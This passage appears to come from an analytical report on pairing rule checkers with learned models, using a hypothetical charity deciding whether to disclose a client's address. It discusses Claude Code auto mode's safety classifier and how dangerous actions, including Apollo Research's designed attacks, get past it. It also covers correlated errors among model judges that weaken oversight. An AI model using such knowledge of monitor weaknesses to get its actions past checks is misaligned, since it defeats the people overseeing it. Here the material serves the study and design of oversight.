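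At the charity, it is useful to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. If everyone who claimed to be a paramedic got the address, the rule would protect nobody, but little would go wrong if everyone the control room confirmed got it. The control room's confirmation is therefore a sound basis for an exception, unlike a bare claim. A model trained on people's reactions to single stories might approve disclosure in both cases.

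Language models seem to need training before they make exceptions as people do. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) found that they followed a stated policy in cases where people would depart from it. Fine-tuning OpenAI's models on only 50 examples, which included people's explanations as well as their yes-or-no answers, brought their decisions closer to people's, even in situations unlike the training examples. Google's Gemini models also improved, but with 303 examples. Newer models may be less rigid before fine-tuning. Rigidity is an advantage, though, when a rule is meant to be a firm limit.

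Learned exceptions also bring back the problem of the persuasive caller, because a model that has learned to accept good reasons will also accept bad reasons that look good. Awad and colleagues also point out that learned systems go wrong when an exception is very different from their training data. Allowing an exception that 55% of people accept would also overrule the other 45%.

The charity could avoid most of this by keeping the learned model out of live decisions. The model's repeated objections would show staff where the rule may lack an exception. Staff would add the exceptions they accept to the rule, and the checker would apply them to every caller, so no caller could argue with the result. Surveys like the one about queues could help staff separate exceptions that nearly everyone accepts from those that divide people, which they could leave out.

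### Taking a second look

A system can also have a slower model reconsider a case before sending it to a person. Claude Code's auto mode does this for permissions, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives its error rates. Its classifier decides whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. The arrangement resembles a moral hybrid in that explicit rules come first and a learned model follows, though the classifier's decisions are not moral judgments.

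Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without the classifier. So do edits to files inside the project, which users can usually undo. Most other actions go to the classifier, which first gives an immediate yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, it then rereads the same material and reasons step by step before making a final decision. In both stages, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

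| | Real actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Real dangerous actions missed (of 52) | Invented data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes about 810 of the 850 wrong blocks but lets through about 5 more of the 52 dangerous actions. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. If there are 10 for every 10,000 safe ones, the second look prevents about 810 wrong blocks and misses about one more dangerous action. It is then worthwhile unless missing a dangerous action is more than about 780 times as bad as a wrong block. If dangerous actions are ten times as common, that threshold falls to about 78. A wrong block usually makes the agent retry once, so the second look is probably worthwhile for everyday programming but may not be for work on a company's main database.

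The 17% rests on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with the help of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that designed attacks against it. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but the attacks differ from the 52 real actions, so this doesn't show how far the 17% has fallen. An independent stress test published in 2026 also found that dangerous actions can get past auto mode's checks.

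In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it might have taken a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. In these cases the classifier accepted appeals it should have rejected, which supports the argument that a rule open to appeal is not a firm limit. Anthropic's August 2026 post lists hard denies among the recent additions to auto mode.

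The second look also adds reasoning but no new information, because it uses the same material as the first with only the final instruction changed. It reconsiders only blocks, so it can't catch anything the first stage wrongly let through. A similar arrangement at the charity would only lift refusals. Suppose all 400 conflicts were refusals and a slower model judged 90% of them correctly. It would correct 54 of the 60 wrong refusals and wrongly lift 34 of the 340 right ones. Total errors would fall from 60 to 40, but 34 of the 40 would be addresses given to the wrong people. The charity could reduce this danger by having the slower model ring the control room or check the consent records, which would provide new information.

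In auto mode, Claude Code still stops and asks the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the session. This trigger depends on repeated blocks, not on the classifier's confidence or the stakes. Repeated blocks may mean that the agent is pushing towards something the user doesn't want. The classifier's second stage makes the trigger practical by reducing wrong blocks. At a wrong-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 safe actions to collect 20 wrong blocks, compared with about 235 with the first stage alone.

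The charity could borrow the idea and alert a member of staff after three refused requests about the same client, whoever made them. The ex-partner who calls 20 times would then trigger an alert, and staff could warn the client instead of reconsidering the refusal. But counting refusals can't reveal a dangerous action that the classifier allowed.

Anthropic says that Claude Code sessions with a user present now usually start in auto mode. Part of its argument for the change is a study in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Users can still write an ask rule that forces a prompt for particular commands. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers rely on.

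## Judging afterwards whether a conflict deserved review

Anthropic had to decide which actions were dangerous before it could report that auto mode missed 17% of them. The charity's count of 60 wrong defaults a day likewise requires deciding which defaults were wrong, and every comparison of its triggers depends on that count. In image recognition, a photograph's label shows which network was wrong. Moral conflicts seldom come with an agreed answer, so the designer has to choose a standard for calling a default wrong. The standard could be one reviewer's verdict, the majority verdict of several reviewers, or derivability, meaning whether the decision follows from the written rules.

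### One refusal, three labels

Suppose the charity's rule allows disclosure if the client has consented or the caller works for an emergency service. A midwife calls, and the hospital confirms who she is. She wants to visit a client who is eight months pregnant and has missed two appointments. The rule checker finds no consent and doesn't count a midwife as an emergency service, so it returns "forbidden". The learned model gives disclosure a probability of 0.85. The system follows the rule and refuses.

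The charity later checks whether the refusal was a mistake. The first reviewer thinks the midwife should have had the address, so by that reviewer's judgment this is a missed conflict. Two colleagues disagree because the client may be avoiding the hospital on purpose, so by majority the refusal was right. Under the derivability standard, the refusal is defensible because it follows from a narrow reading of "emergency service". A broad reading would have supported disclosure, so the charity learns that its rule needs to define the term.

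Such differences add up. Suppose careful review would find the usual 60 wrong defaults, and four in five of them follow from the written rules. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) found about that share among one kind of moderation error at Reddit. Suppose also that a reviewer working quickly gives the right label only 95% of the time, and that three quick reviewers make their mistakes independently. If preventing one error is worth ten reviews, a band of conflicts is worth reviewing when more than 10% of its defaults are wrong.

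| Standard | Defaults labelled wrong | Margin 0.5–0.7 | Margin 0.7–0.9 | Margin above 0.9 | Conflicts that seem worth reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 60 | 6% | 18% | 50% | 160 |
| One quick reviewer | 74 | 11% | 21% | 50% | 400 |
| Majority of three quick reviewers | 62 | 7% | 19% | 50% | 160 |
| Derivability | 12 | 1% | 4% | 10% | 0 |

The quick reviewer makes the weakest band look worse than it is. The default is right in 225 of that band's 240 conflicts, and a 5% error rate on those adds about 11 false errors to the 14 or so real ones the reviewer finds. The charity would then review everything, at a total cost of 400 a day instead of 310. Under derivability it would review nothing, and the total cost would be 600 by the careful reviewer's count. The bands keep the same order under every standard, so here the standard affects how many conflicts the charity reviews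 but not which band it reviews first. That might change if defensible errors were concentrated in one band.

Derivability gives a low error count partly because the default is the rule checker's own verdict, and a refusal that follows the rule is almost by definition derivable from it. The exceptions are cases in which the checker misread the rule or had the wrong facts, such as when nobody entered a consent form into the database. A clear rule that turns away paramedics would produce no errors by this standard. If the model's verdict were the default, the same standard would count most departures from a clear rule as errors, so it favours the rule checker whichever verdict is the default.

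### What more reviewers add

A majority vote removes mistakes that reviewers make independently. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compared trained content reviewers' labels with labels settled by experts. A majority of three scored 3.4 F1 points higher than a single reviewer in one policy area and 2.7 points higher in another, a modest gain for three times the labour.

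People who read the same rules can still reach different verdicts. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, studied 2,160 conversations in which AI agents handled simulated airline and retail customers. Im and a colleague each labelled 120 of them without seeing any automatic score. They agreed 65% of the time on whether the agent had complied with the written policy. After meeting to align their criteria, they judged again and agreed 74% of the time. But kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.306, because both called most conversations compliant and random labels in the same proportions would have matched about 63% of the time. They had to settle at least one label in 62 of the 120 conversations, although these were ordinary requests about bookings and orders.

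The failure rate also depended heavily on the standard. It was 46.6% of all conversations when they were checked against an answer key with the correct final state of the customer's records, but about 4% when a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, read the transcripts without the key. The model gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice. But it passed all 11 labelled conversations in which the agent had made a change the policy forbade, with or without the policy in its prompt. A stronger model passed 6 of the 11 without the policy. With the policy, it failed all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations. A charity that replaced its reviewers with a model could therefore get consistent labels that were mostly wrong.

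Adding reviewers also helps little when people hold different values. Suppose 60% of the charity's staff would give the midwife the address. A random panel of three would vote for disclosure 65% of the time, so two such panels would disagree 46% of the time. Whether the refusal counted as a missed conflict would depend largely on who was on the panel.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of disagreement. Reviewers may misunderstand the task and need training. The rules may be unclear and need rewriting. Or reviewers may hold different values, which calls for deliberation about whose views to include. A majority vote doesn't distinguish between these causes and can hide minority views.

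Oesterling and colleagues trained a small, readable model on each reviewer's past labels to tell apart the causes of disagreement without asking reviewers to explain themselves. They then compared the features that led each person to call a text unsafe, using 350 chatbot conversations that were each rated by 123 people. Some raters had marked a conversation unsafe because of the user's message, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, a case the instructions didn't settle. Most demographic groups also had their own patterns of flagging replies that the overall majority considered safe. The small models are approximations, and they matched between 71% and 91% of labels in tests.

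Oesterling and colleagues admit that unclear rules and different values are hard to separate, because clarifying a rule often requires a moral choice. If the charity defines "emergency service" to include midwives, it has also decided to what extent a pregnant client may avoid being found.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares people's ethical judgments with those of language models. It uses the majority label as a practical point of comparison, explicitly not as moral truth, and excludes items without a usable majority from the affected scores. If the charity also excluded conflicts on which its reviewers were split or unsure, its miss rate would describe only the easier cases.

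### Checking decisions against the rules at Reddit

O'Herlihy and Català, who both work at Reddit, argue that agreement with human moderators is the wrong target when rules allow more than one decision. They tested the derivability standard on more than 193,000 moderation decisions by a language model. A second model, the auditor, received each post, the proposed decision, Reddit's rules, and the community's own rules and precedents. It wrote out its reasoning, cited a rule, rated the weight of precedent and recorded whether the rules could also support the opposite decision. It then classified the decision as clearly authorised, plausibly supported or indefensible.

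Their Defensibility Index is the share of decisions in the first two classes. Their Ambiguity Index is the share for which the rules could also support the opposite decision.

| | Random sample (26,902 decisions) | Sample with extra contested cases (19,899) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score against human moderators | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility Index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Gap | 46.6 points | 33 points |
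| Ambiguity Index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Apparent misses that were defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |

An apparent miss is a post that the model approved and a moderator removed. The auditor judged that about four in five of these approvals were consistent with the rules.

The gap overstates the difference between the two standards because F1 ignores the posts that the model and the moderators both approved, so it can be low even when they agree on most posts. In the contested sample, they disagreed on 6,760 of 19,899 decisions, so they agreed on 66%. Using that figure, the gap is about 21 points instead of 33.

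The 80% figure also needs careful interpretation. Approvals are easier to defend than removals because most moderation rules forbid things, so an approval needs only the absence of a violation, while a removal needs a rule that authorises it. A moderator's removal isn't necessarily wrong when an approval is defensible, since the moderator may have applied a norm that the community never wrote down.

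The auditor can also be wrong. O'Herlihy and Català compared it with 121 people on only 30 cases and found a correlation of 0.66. They also ran it 1,000 times on each of 100 contested cases, half of them chosen because earlier verdicts had flipped. In 44 of the 100 cases, it called the decision indefensible in more than 10% but less than 90% of the runs. The result of a single audit of such a case depends partly on chance, as does a single quick reviewer's label.

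Reddit has not put the method into production, but the paper describes how its scores would decide which communities a model could moderate alone. A community would qualify if it had at least 25 audited decisions, a Defensibility Index of at least 90% and an Ambiguity Index of at most 15%. People would moderate the rest. On past data this would have automated 78.6% of decisions, and 2.72% of the automated ones would have been indefensible, compared with 5.66% without the test. That is a 52% reduction, although the paper gives 64.9%. The ambiguity limit accounted for most of the selection, since lowering the defensibility threshold to 85% admitted no more communities.

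O'Herlihy and Català also built a score for single decisions from the probabilities behind the auditor's answers. It averaged about 0.91 for defensible decisions and 0.71 for indefensible ones, so a designer could use it to escalate individual cases. The model's ordinary confidence was between 0.95 and 0.99 whether or not it agreed with the moderators.

The charity could apply the community test to each of its rules. Conflicts over the undefined "emergency service" would go to staff, because either answer is defensible. But if the rule plainly required consent and made no exception for paramedics, refusing a paramedic would be defensible and unambiguous, and the system would handle those calls without staff. Using this test to trigger review would expose unclear rules but not clear, harmful ones, so it suits an organisation that already has another way of discovering that its rules are bad.

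### Disagreement as a sign of unclear rules

The most useful result from Reddit may be that more detailed rules reduce ambiguity. O'Herlihy and Català audited the same 37,286 decisions from one large community, r/AskReddit, against three versions of its rules. With only the rules' titles, the Ambiguity Index was 18.2%. Adding short descriptions reduced it to 8.8%, and adding exceptions and worked examples reduced it to 7.4%. For removals, it fell from 32.0% to 10.2%. The Defensibility Index barely changed, from 97.4% to 98.1%. More than half of the ambiguity came from missing detail, which an organisation can add to its rules once instead of paying for a review every time.

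Disagreement among models can also show where rules need work. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other and gave them to twelve models. They scored how strongly each answer favoured each value and measured the spread of the scores. They then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour. All five models broke the specification in 9.7% of cases where their answers differed most, compared with 0.7% of cases where their answers were similar.

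If five very different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. Some of the requests carried a risk of harm but could have come from a legitimate researcher, so helping broke the safety principles and refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions. The charity has the same problem when its rules protect both a client's wishes and her safety without ranking them.

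Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 judged whether the answers complied, though o3 was also one of the five models being checked. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers, and the other two flagged about 36%. The judges often disagreed, with a kappa (a version for three judges) of 0.42. The 9.7% counts an answer as a violation if at least two judges flagged it, and the figure rises to 49.4% if one is enough. Zhang and colleagues found that most of these disagreements came from different readings of the specification, so derivability can be as disputed as the moral question. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the requests were designed to be hard, so the rates don't predict ordinary use.

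Better rules won't remove every disagreement. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a labelling project that revised its guidelines after about 50 pilot cases and then had five people label each item. Disagreements remained, but all five people chose different labels in only about 1% of cases, which the paper treats as evidence that unclear guidelines were not the main cause. That inference is weak, because an instruction with two plausible readings would split five people three to two rather than lead them to five different labels. A better test is to rewrite the rule and ask again. If the charity defines "emergency service" and its staff still disagree about midwives, the remaining disagreement is probably about values.

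### Dilemmas that models nearly always escalate

The choice of standard also affects how to read the Moral Machine test by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, in which models escalated 68% to 100% of the dilemmas. If an error is four times as bad as a review, escalating that often was mostly correct, because the cost rule then requires at least 75% accuracy to act alone and no model predicted people's choices more than 71.4% of the time. The most accurate model among those given a hint reached 70.4%, so it should have acted alone only if an error was less than about 3.4 times as bad as a review.

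The models' escalation rates didn't track their accuracy, though. Among the models given a hint, Qwen3.5-9B had both the lowest accuracy (61.2%) and the lowest escalation rate (68.3%). A trigger that fires on nearly every case also doesn't help reviewers decide which cases to review first.

An "error" in this test is a failure to match one survey respondent's choice. If people split 65 to 35 on a dilemma, a model that always predicted the majority choice would still be counted as wrong 35% of the time. A human reviewer would add one more opinion without correcting anything. Under the derivability standard, if no rule ranks the two groups of people, either choice is defensible, so there are no errors for the trigger to catch.

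Escalation is still proper caution when the person who receives the case has a right to decide it. A client is entitled to decide whether a charity may give her address to a midwife, even if most people would choose differently, so the charity should ring her. The overturn rate is a poor measure of whether that call was worthwhile. There is much less reason to send the same question to a randomly chosen member of staff.

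### Who sets the cost of an error

Once the charity has a standard, it still has to put a number on how bad each error is, and critics can object that the number contains a moral view. Counting a wrong disclosure as ten times as bad as a wrong refusal gives clients in hiding priority over clients who need an ambulance. Under the earlier assumptions about reviewers, only callers in the strongest margin band should be able to appeal at that ratio, while callers in all three bands should be able to if the two errors were equally bad.

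Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, make a broader version of this objection. They argue that polling people doesn't avoid moral theory, because someone has to choose whose judgments count, how to collect them and how to combine them. In one of their examples, a platform must decide whether to remove the war photograph "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child. If the platform puts historical preservation first, it must leave the photograph up. If it gives removal three moral points and leaving it up four, and permits any option with a positive score, it may do either. Baum and Slavkovik also consider seeking outside input in a dilemma morally significant, which would make the trigger part of the system's ethics too.

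The best reply is that people can read and challenge a published estimate of how much worse one error is than another. *A Word on Machine Ethics* argues that ethics depends on debate, which requires openness about the norms and a right to contest them, and that a model of averaged judgments offers neither. Such an estimate provides some of both. A tenants' group could argue that a wrong disclosure is fifty times as bad as a wrong refusal, and the charity could recalculate its queue the same day. An agent that decides for itself when to ask uses a hidden threshold, which nobody can challenge like this.

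Publication alone is a weak safeguard. A charity would also have to give clients and refused callers a practical way to object, though some of them will never learn that a system made a decision about them. The charity should publish its standard of error along with the ratio, since a ratio of ten led to 0, 160 or 400 reviews depending on the standard.

### What would settle the question

Nobody has published a comparison of these standards on a moral hybrid. A useful study would take several hundred real conflicts and have single reviewers, panels and rule auditors label each one without seeing the default. It would then score every trigger against every standard. If one trigger scored best on all of them, designers could choose it without first agreeing on what counts as an error. If the best trigger depended on the standard, they would have to justify their standard before claiming that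 a trigger works.

The researchers should also record why each reviewer decided as they did, rewrite the rules that divided them and repeat the labelling. This would separate disagreements caused by unclear wording from those that persist. Follow-up calls could establish facts, such as whether a caller was a paramedic, but not whether a client's wish to stay hidden should outweigh her safety.

Reddit could run a simpler test on the approvals that moderators reversed. It could give the auditor the moderators' removals of the same posts, without saying who made them. If the auditor defended most of the removals too, the rules would be ambiguous. If it defended only the approvals, the moderators would be enforcing norms that the rules leave out, and the communities could decide whether to add those norms to the rules.

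## Errors on which the rule and the model agree

The charity can apply any standard of error only to decisions that somebody looks at. A trigger that escalates only conflicts can therefore catch at most 60 of the charity's 100 daily errors, whatever margin it uses, because the rule and the model agree on the other 40. The trigger that Fridman and colleagues used with two image-recognition networks had a similar ceiling of 57.6%. The ceiling depends on how independently the two parts fail.

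### Independence in a two-by-two table

Two parts fail independently if knowing that one is wrong about a case doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong. The table sorts the charity's daily decisions by which part is wrong.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule right** | 9,560 | 340 | 9,900 |
| **Rule wrong** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **Total** | 9,620 | 380 | 10,000 |

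The model is wrong in 3.8% of all decisions. If the two parts failed independently, it would also be wrong in 3.8% of the cases that the rule gets wrong. Of the 100 cases a day that the rule gets wrong at the charity, the model would then get about 4 wrong too, and reviewing every conflict would catch the other 96. In the table, the model is wrong in 40 of those 100 cases, ten times as many.

This is hard to see in the overall agreement rate. The charity's two verdicts match in 96.0% of decisions, but independent parts with the same error rates would match in 95.3%, because both would usually be right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard correction called error consistency. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the gap between chance agreement and perfect agreement, so 0 means independence and 1 means that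 both parts fail on exactly the same cases. The charity's score is 0.15, which is further from independence than it looks. The model makes so many more errors than the rule that the score could not exceed about 0.41 even if the model repeated every one of the rule's mistakes. For a disagreement trigger, the more useful number is the share of the default's errors that the other part also makes, which is 40% here.

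### Programs written apart

Software engineers had this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs every version and takes the majority answer. Some systems used only two versions and responded when their results differed. A Swedish railway system, for example, turned its signals red. Some engineers also proposed testing software by running two versions on many cases and treating matching outputs as correct.

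In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent, a figure calculated from the paper's test statistic.

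About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. One was in the check for whether three radar points lie on a straight line. They do when the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested one small problem and concluded only that N-version systems may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume the versions fail independently, not that the method fails.

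In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents wrote in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, while 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Shared failures occurred across languages and vendors.

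A majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, so voting did much less against mistakes that several programs shared. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found the same pattern on 224 programming problems. Mixing code from different models reduced the overlap in failures but left it far above the level expected if the programs failed independently.

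### Why a rule and a model can fail together

One explanation Knight and Leveson offered for their result is that some cases are harder than others. Suppose 1,000 of the charity's daily decisions are hard, and all 100 of the rule's errors and 300 of the model's fall among them. Even if the rule and the model fail independently within that group, they will share about 30 errors instead of 4.

A more direct cause of shared errors is using the same model to supply the facts and judge the action. A rule checker needs facts such as "the client has consented", and a designer may use one language model both to extract them from the conversation and to decide whether the action is acceptable. If that model misreads one call in 500 in a way that reverses the right answer, the charity gets 20 shared errors a day, however good its rules and training data are. The charity could avoid most of these errors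 by reading consent from its database and asking the ambulance control room who the caller is.

Staff may also have used the same file of past calls to write the rules and train the model. If nobody in that file ever posed as a client's sister, neither the rules nor the model will be equipped to handle a caller who does. Using half the file for each would help a little, but both halves would still come from the same telephone line and the same years.

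Finally, the rule and the model may lack the same context. If the system judges each answer in a call separately, both will approve harmless-looking answers that together reveal a client's routine. A better rule or model doesn't help unless it also receives the rest of the call.

### When conflicts become rarer

A manager who sees the number of conflicts fall might conclude that the system is improving. The table shows why this doesn't follow. If the rule makes R errors, the model makes M and they share S, then

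conflicts = R + M − 2S,

which at the charity is 100 + 380 − 80, or 400. Each additional shared error removes two conflicts, one in which the rule was wrong and one in which the model was.

Suppose the charity retrains its model on its own past decisions, most of which followed the rule, and the model now copies the rule in half of the cases where the two used to conflict. Or suppose staff add exceptions to the rule and correct the model's training data, and the rule and the model now both give the right answer in half of those cases.

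| | Before | Model copies the rule | Rule and model improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Defaults that reviewers overturn | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Shared errors | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| All wrong defaults | 100 | 100 | 70 |

Reviewers would see the same queue in both cases, with 200 conflicts and an overturn rate of 15%, so they could not use the records of reviewed conflicts to tell the two systems apart. If they review every conflict, the system that copies the rule ends the day with 70 uncorrected errors and the improved one with 40.

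### Language models as second opinions

Measurements of language models since 2025 suggest that adding another learned model catches fewer shared errors than a designer might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when their designs differed.

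Those percentages don't carry over directly to a moral hybrid. When the only answers are "permitted" and "forbidden", two parts that are both wrong always give the same answer, so what matters is how often both are wrong about the same case. Goel and colleagues used a measure that accounts for this and found that, across 130 models, the more capable models also made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. If it continues, a stronger learned model will make fewer errors, but a second learned model used alongside it will catch a smaller share of them.

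When a panel of models judges other texts, the models share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were all right on 290 of about 1,000 items and all wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one item. A unanimous verdict could therefore be wrong up to 15% of the time. The paper calculates the effective number of independent judges as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates 3.5 for a panel of ten, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

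*Agreement Is Not Alignment* reports that three leading models each matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of moral labels, and that the leading models matched one another on 91%. If the labels have two values and the figures cover the same items, the formula for conflicts implies that a typical pair departs from the majority together on about 7% of items, compared with 1.3% if their departures were independent. The majority may be wrong on some of these items, but a second model would not flag most of the cases in which the first departs from the majority. One possible reason is that, as *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports, models from four companies had very similar moral profiles, usually choosing care and fairness and rarely loyalty or sanctity.

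Agreement can still be strong evidence. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, two people checked 400 conversations that eleven model judges had marked right or wrong. The judges' verdict matched the people's on 99.1% of the conversations where the judges were unanimous and 94.8% of those where they split. These percentages are consistent with 1 error among about 111 unanimous verdicts and 15 among the other 289. Those judges had a reference answer to compare with, though, which a charity deciding about an address does not have.

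### Rules beside a learned judge

These studies all compare learned models with one another. A rule checker works differently, so its errors might overlap less with a model's. The closest test is *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which studies software that checks the actions of coding agents, not moral decisions. One layer matched the text of each action against 174 patterns, and four language models judged the same actions. People had labelled 560 of the actions as ones to block.

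| Pair | Misses by each | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a language model | 75 and 59 | 8 | 7 |
| Two language models | 59 and 59 | 6 | 29 |

The language model caught 68 of the 75 actions that the rules missed, but only half of those that another language model missed. This is the best available argument for pairing a model with rules when a designer wants disagreement to expose errors. The pairing would probably lose part of this advantage if a language model supplied the facts that the rules need, instead of the rules being applied directly to the raw text.

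The result is also less certain than it looks in the table, because it rests on seven cases. Yang chose a test for independence before collecting most of the data, and no pair of rules and model passed it. When the rules missed a case, one model's odds of missing it too could have been anywhere from a third to ten times its odds when the rules caught the case. Yang concludes only that the study detected no overlap.

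The results also depended on where the cases came from. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two collections that had helped shape them and 53% in one from an area they didn't cover. Even there, no language model missed more than 3 of the 46 actions that the rules let through. But on 558 risky commands collected by another team, the rules missed 431 and the best model missed 336, so both missed at least 209 of the same commands. On Yang's scale, their overlap was about midway between independence and complete overlap, and much of it came from cases that were hard for every layer. No attacker adapted to the system in any of these tests. A caller who knows the charity's rules would look for a story that satisfies both the rule checker and the model.

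Yang also found that improving one part of the system may not reduce shared errors. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but every panel of three models had already caught the actions those rules newly blocked. Similarly, if the charity added an exception because reviewers kept overturning refusals, the exception would remove conflicts but none of the 40 shared errors.

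### Auditing the agreements

Finding shared errors requires staff to check cases where the rule and the model agree, and the obvious method is to audit a random sample. With 40 errors in 9,600 agreements, they would find an average of one error per 240 audits. On the losses assumed earlier, the average shared error is as bad as 24 reviews, so correcting individual cases would justify only a tenth of the audit effort. Auditing only high-stakes cases has the same problem, because reviewing all 1,920 high-stakes agreements would find 8 errors and prevent losses equal to 800 reviews.

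An audit can be worth the effort if one error reveals a cause that recurs. Suppose a quarter of the shared errors, or 10 a day, come from the missing rule about a client's days and bus routes. That is one error in every 960 agreements, so staff would need about 960 audits to find one. A new rule would save the equivalent of about 240 reviews a day, which would make up for the search in four days. Random audits also tend to find the most common causes first, which a list of suspicious topics written in advance may not do.

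An audit that finds no errors is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true error rate is e, the chance that n random audits find nothing is (1 − e)ⁿ. For 300 audits, this chance falls to 5% when e is about 1%, so a charity that finds no errors can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. But 1% of 9,600 is 96 errors a day, more than the 60 among the conflicts. At the charity's actual rate of one in 240, 300 audits would find no errors 29% of the time. The charity would need about 720 audits without an error to rule out that rate with 95% confidence.

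Such a sample is too small to rule out rare disasters. Ruling out a rate of one fatal error per 100,000 agreements would take about 300,000 clean audits. Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They also conclude that when failures must be extremely rare, no feasible experiment can show that separately written programs fail independently. Cases where a rare error could be disastrous therefore need a compulsory review or a firm rule, whatever the audit finds.

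Auditors also make errors, and these matter more among agreements than among conflicts because so few of the defaults are wrong. A quick reviewer who is mistaken 5% of the time would wrongly object to about 15 of 300 agreements and rightly object to about one. Someone therefore has to check each objection carefully before the charity counts it. If such a reviewer objected to none of the 300, the charity would have reason to doubt the audit.

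The auditors also need information that the system didn't have. If they read only the system's summary of a call, they will repeat any mistake in the summary. They should hear the recording, see the client's file and, for some cases, ring the caller back, without knowing the verdict of the rule or the model. This makes each audit more expensive than an ordinary review. Using a language model instead would be cheaper but would bring back the problem of shared errors. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) tested three models on 100 excerpts from maths tutoring and found that they agreed with one another (kappa about 0.77) much more than with the verdict that people had settled on (about 0.56).

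### Measuring the overlap in a given system

Designers can find out how useful a disagreement trigger is by filling in the two-by-two table for their own system. Reviewed conflicts supply two of its cells, and a random audit of agreements supplies the other two. Suppose the charity audits 720 agreements, which would take about a week at 100 a day if each takes no longer than a normal review. If its rule checker and model failed independently, it would expect 0.3 errors in that sample, with a chance of about 1 in 300 of finding three or more. If they shared 40 errors a day, it would expect three. Finding no errors would therefore be strong evidence against an overlap that large, and finding three would be strong evidence against independence. If the audit found one or two, staff should keep sampling.

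Test cases with settled answers take less work, since a designer can fill the set with situations in which errors are likely, as Yang did with dangerous actions. But they reveal shared errors only in situations that somebody thought of, and the number they find depends on the mix of cases. They can therefore supplement the random sample but not replace it.

The result should change how the charity uses its reviewers' time. If about 4% of the rule's errors are shared, reviewing conflicts can be its main safeguard. If 40% are, even a perfect review of every conflict leaves losses worth 960 reviews a day, and staff should spend their next hour finding out why the rule and the model fail together. The charity would have to repeat the measurement whenever it changed the rules, retrained the model or replaced the software that reads the facts, because any of these can alter the overlap without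 changing the number of conflicts in a way that would alert anyone.

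## How well people review as the number of cases grows

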